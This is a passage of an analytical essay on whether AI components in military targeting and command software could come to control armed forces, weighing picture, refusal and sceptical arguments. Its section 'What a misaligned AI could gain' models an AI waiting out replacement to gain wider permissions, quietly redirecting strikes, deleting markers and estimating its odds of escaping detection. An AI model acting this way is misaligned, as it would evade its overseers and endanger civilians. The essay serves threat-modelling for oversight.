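
### Every decision starts from the picture

A broader answer is that an AI can control forces by shaping the shared picture. No source cited here defends it in full, but the argument would run roughly as follows:

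1. Every recommendation, approval and task relies on the shared picture.
2. The people who use the picture cannot check most of it against an independent source.
3. Whoever controls information that others cannot check controls the decisions based on it.

The school strike at Minab gives premise 2 some support. According to Banner and Backbone, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg about old intelligence and overreliance on Maven. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has called Bloomberg's account inaccurate.

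The main objection is that the argument proves too much. As Hepworth and colleagues point out, any information a commander receives could influence a decision. A weather forecaster can ground a squadron for an afternoon with a bad forecast, but nobody would say the forecaster commands it. Premise 3 fails here because the forecaster cannot choose what the aircraft do instead.

However, if the squadron always bombed a certain bridge when the forecast showed cloud over the coast, a forecaster who knew this could cause that strike at will. The response to a false number in 1980 was just as predictable, because there was a standing instruction to alert American bombers on any indication of attack.

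The picture answer therefore holds only in a narrower form. Publish permission gives control of forces where people or programs respond to the picture in a fixed way and have no second source. Strict read permission gives control only if they respond to the component's answers in the same way.

### People can refuse

The last answer, also a reconstruction, starts from the people who receive tasks:

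1. Soldiers obey people who have authority over them, and software has no such authority.
2. A soldier who receives a wrong task can question or refuse it.
3. An uncrewed weapon carries out any task that meets its rules.
4. Software permissions can therefore give control only over uncrewed forces.

Military doctrine partly supports premise 2. NATO has adopted mission command as its overall philosophy, and Australian doctrine describes subordinates' initiative as a "duty", according to Hepworth and colleagues.

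But the crew may not know that software created the task. In Anduril's sample code, the program that creates a task also fills in its author, so a task from an AI could arrive under an officer's name. By premise 1, the crew should obey that officer.

Checking the officer's authority may not help either. GAO reports that the twelve functions the Pentagon wants from CJADC2 systems include managing authorities, such as rules of engagement, and sending orders to subordinate commanders. If the crew gets both the order and the record of who may issue it from the same compromised system, the order will match the record.

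A defender of the refusal answer could say that people can check orders outside the software. A battery commander can telephone the fires officer, and one call that exposes a false order can put every other crew on guard. This would make it hard for an AI to direct many crewed units for long, but the AI might still get one crew to fire once. Premise 4 is therefore too strong, though it is closer to the truth for lasting command than for a single strike.

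### Four measures of control

Some of the disagreement comes from treating control as one quantity. It helps to measure four things separately:

- The share of outcomes is the fraction of decisions that would have gone differently if the component's output had been different.
- The range of outcomes covers everything the component could bring about by choosing its outputs for that purpose.
- The time left to countermand is the time before an act has an irreversible effect, minus the time people need to notice it and deliver a cancellation.
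- Visibility is the chance that someone notices an act and traces it to the component.

If officers need ten minutes to notice an error and a cancellation takes another five to get through, they have 25 minutes to spare when a strike drone needs 40 minutes to reach its target, but they are too late to stop a battery that fires 30 seconds after it receives a mission.

The task-only answer is mainly about range, because only task permission lets a component bring about something no person has approved. The rushed-approval answer is about share, and the picture answer combines share with low visibility, since people don't notice a missing marker. The refusal answer is partly about time, because a crew that asks questions gives officers more time to countermand an order.

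The software's influence on strikes is hard to measure outside an experiment. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, recorded 64 strikes attributed to US forces in Somalia for the two years before Maven arrived there, and 153 for the next two years. But Banner and Backbone notes that over the same period the US also loosened its targeting rules and moved strike approval down the chain of command, so the figures do not show how many of the additional strikes, if any, happened because of Maven.

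Visibility into how the military uses AI depends on having people who can check. The Brennan Center reported that Hegseth had halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office and closed its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, according to an article reposted on SoylentNews. AI suppliers may also see little of how their products are used. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind, told the BBC that Google seemed to have "limited visibility" into how the Pentagon was using its AI, according to IBTimes UK.

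### Hard cases

| Case | Share of outcomes | Range of outcomes | Time left to countermand | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task permission over sensors only | All choices of where to look, and an unknown share of strikes | What people see, plus risks such as exposing a radar | Seconds to turn a camera back, but a missed truck may be gone | Tasks appear in a log, but unseen targets do not |
| Recommender with automatic approval | Every proposal | Any strike it can propose | The time between the proposal and the launch | High if someone reads the log |
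| Uncrewed weapons with access that officers can revoke in a minute | Every task it sends | Any target in range | Often none for the first shots | High once the weapons fire |
| One reader for every headquarters | Unknown, perhaps small at each | Any decision on which someone consults it | Until people act on the answer | Low |

The sensor case is awkward for the task-only answer, which, taken literally, implies that a component steering a camera controls forces while one that ranks the day's targets does not. Supporters could limit premise 1 to weapons and movement, but they would then have to ignore how the camera affects later strikes, as with the drone that found nine launchers in one valley and only one in the other.

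Automatic approval amounts to task permission, like the automatic mode in Palantir's tools. Software that carries out a proposal after 60 seconds unless an officer objects is harder to classify. The officer can stop any individual strike, but every proposal the officer has no time to read goes ahead.

Whether one minute is fast enough to revoke access depends on the weapon. Suppose an AI can task 20 uncrewed launchers that each carry six rockets and fire one every ten seconds. All 120 rockets would be gone within 50 seconds. If the weapon were an uncrewed ship that needed three hours to come within range, one minute would be plenty.

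The minute also starts only when someone notices the problem, and revoking access may not cancel tasks the software has already sent. Limiting the rate of fire would help more. If each launcher accepted only one single-rocket mission every five minutes, 100 of the 120 rockets would remain after the first minute.

A read-only assistant shared by every headquarters poses a risk that is hard to see from any one of them. Suppose an assistant misses an important warning 5 percent of the time. If all eleven combatant commands asked one shared assistant the same question and it answered them identically, there would be a 5 percent chance that they all missed the warning. If they used eleven assistants whose errors were independent, that chance would be practically zero.

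The task-only answer is right that this read-only AI cannot start anything. But the AI can make every headquarters wrong about the same thing at the same time, so none of them can correct the others. Its effects are still limited to what officers might do with a false or incomplete answer.

### What a misaligned AI could gain

The component described so far might only be making mistakes. A misaligned AI could also choose when to act and change its behaviour to avoid detection. The following thought experiment uses invented numbers and does not assume that any AI now in Maven is misaligned.

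An AI with read permission could learn which batteries have no crew, how long officers take to revoke access and which other components can send tasks. It might then wait for someone to widen its permissions, as military commands tend to do over time.

If the AI waits for task permission, the command might replace it first. If each month there is a 10 percent chance that someone gives it the permission and a 5 percent chance that the command replaces it, it has about a two in three chance of getting the permission before it is replaced. Replacing models more often would make waiting less attractive, unless the next model had the same aims.

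Recommend permission is well suited to gradually steering which targets are struck. The American campaign against Iran averaged about 340 targets a day. At that pace, an AI that changed 2 percent of the choices would redirect about 200 strikes in a month, more than the 120 rockets it could fire in the launcher example. Each strike could look reasonable to the officer who approved it.

The AI would also have to avoid discovery. If each redirected strike had a separate 1 percent chance of exposing it, it would have only about a 13 percent chance of getting through the month undetected. It could improve its chances by redirecting fewer strikes, but it would then have less influence. Publish permission would let it steer strikes in a similar way, most quietly by deleting markers.

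Task permission over uncrewed weapons lets an AI act openly until someone cuts it off. It is the only one of these options that needs no cooperation from an officer at the time. But everyone would notice, and people would have to reload the launchers. The AI would have caused a lot of destruction without gaining lasting command of a force.

An AI with task permission could also send ordinary tasks for months while waiting for a better moment, or use sensor tasks to steer people quietly. Task permission would be most useful to it if a single irreversible strike would serve its aims, but recommend or publish permission might be more useful if it needed influence over a long campaign, because people would keep supplying and repairing the forces.

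### The sceptical case

A sceptic could accept all of this for one command post and still deny that an AI could control a country's forces, first because those forces do not share one network. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon will not have a single data repository or integration layer. When GAO reported in April 2025, the Pacific command was using the Joint Fires Network for targeting, Central Command had its own environment for sharing information with allies, and Transportation Command had a logistics dashboard. GAO also lists nuclear command and control as a separate system.

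These systems are hard to connect. Full command and control in a contested area would mean linking hundreds of critical systems, many with proprietary designs and interfaces. The services can classify their data but cannot authorise the necessary transfers between classification levels, and officials blamed this for some of the longest delays. Intelligence agencies often do not share their data with the wider Pentagon. Allies such as Australia and Japan cannot join the same data-sharing network if each shares data with the United States but not with the other.

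GAO recommended a framework to guide investment and track progress, a way to share lessons from experiments, and a plan to address the main obstacles. The Pentagon partly agreed with the framework and agreed with the other two. GAO lists all three recommendations as still open.

This is good evidence that a component in one system could not simply task everything else in early 2025, but weaker evidence about late 2026. Defense One reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" systems and told a conference that he wanted a "golden thread" of data running from sensors to decisions and actions. According to CSIS, the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network together.

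Some barriers to sharing intelligence between countries may also become easier to overcome. CSIS describes a Maven feature that processes requests to share intelligence and automatically sends releasable products to partners' networks. Even GAO found some officials who worried about the opposite of fragmentation, which is dependence on a single software provider.

Fragmentation can also make an AI harder to stop. A component with credentials in eight separate systems would have a smaller range in each, but people might need longer to countermand it. An officer may have to find and revoke all eight credentials, and there may be no single log of what the component has done.

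The second reason for scepticism is that a brigade can continue with its commander's last stated intent if it loses its connection or stops trusting the network. This would limit an AI that tried to direct every unit's movements, but it would help less against false information about things the brigade cannot see, such as a launcher 60 kilometres away. Western militaries also differ considerably in how they practise mission command, according to research that Hepworth and colleagues cite, so a plan that relies on local initiative may work better in one army than another.

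The third reason is that crews would not obey. A single deceived crew can cause a disaster, but a campaign needs thousands of people to fly, drive, refuel and repair things for weeks, and many of them would compare what they were doing with what they knew of the war. For today's mostly crewed forces, I find this the most convincing part of the sceptical case. It will become less convincing as armies buy more weapons that fire without a crew, although people will still have to resupply them.
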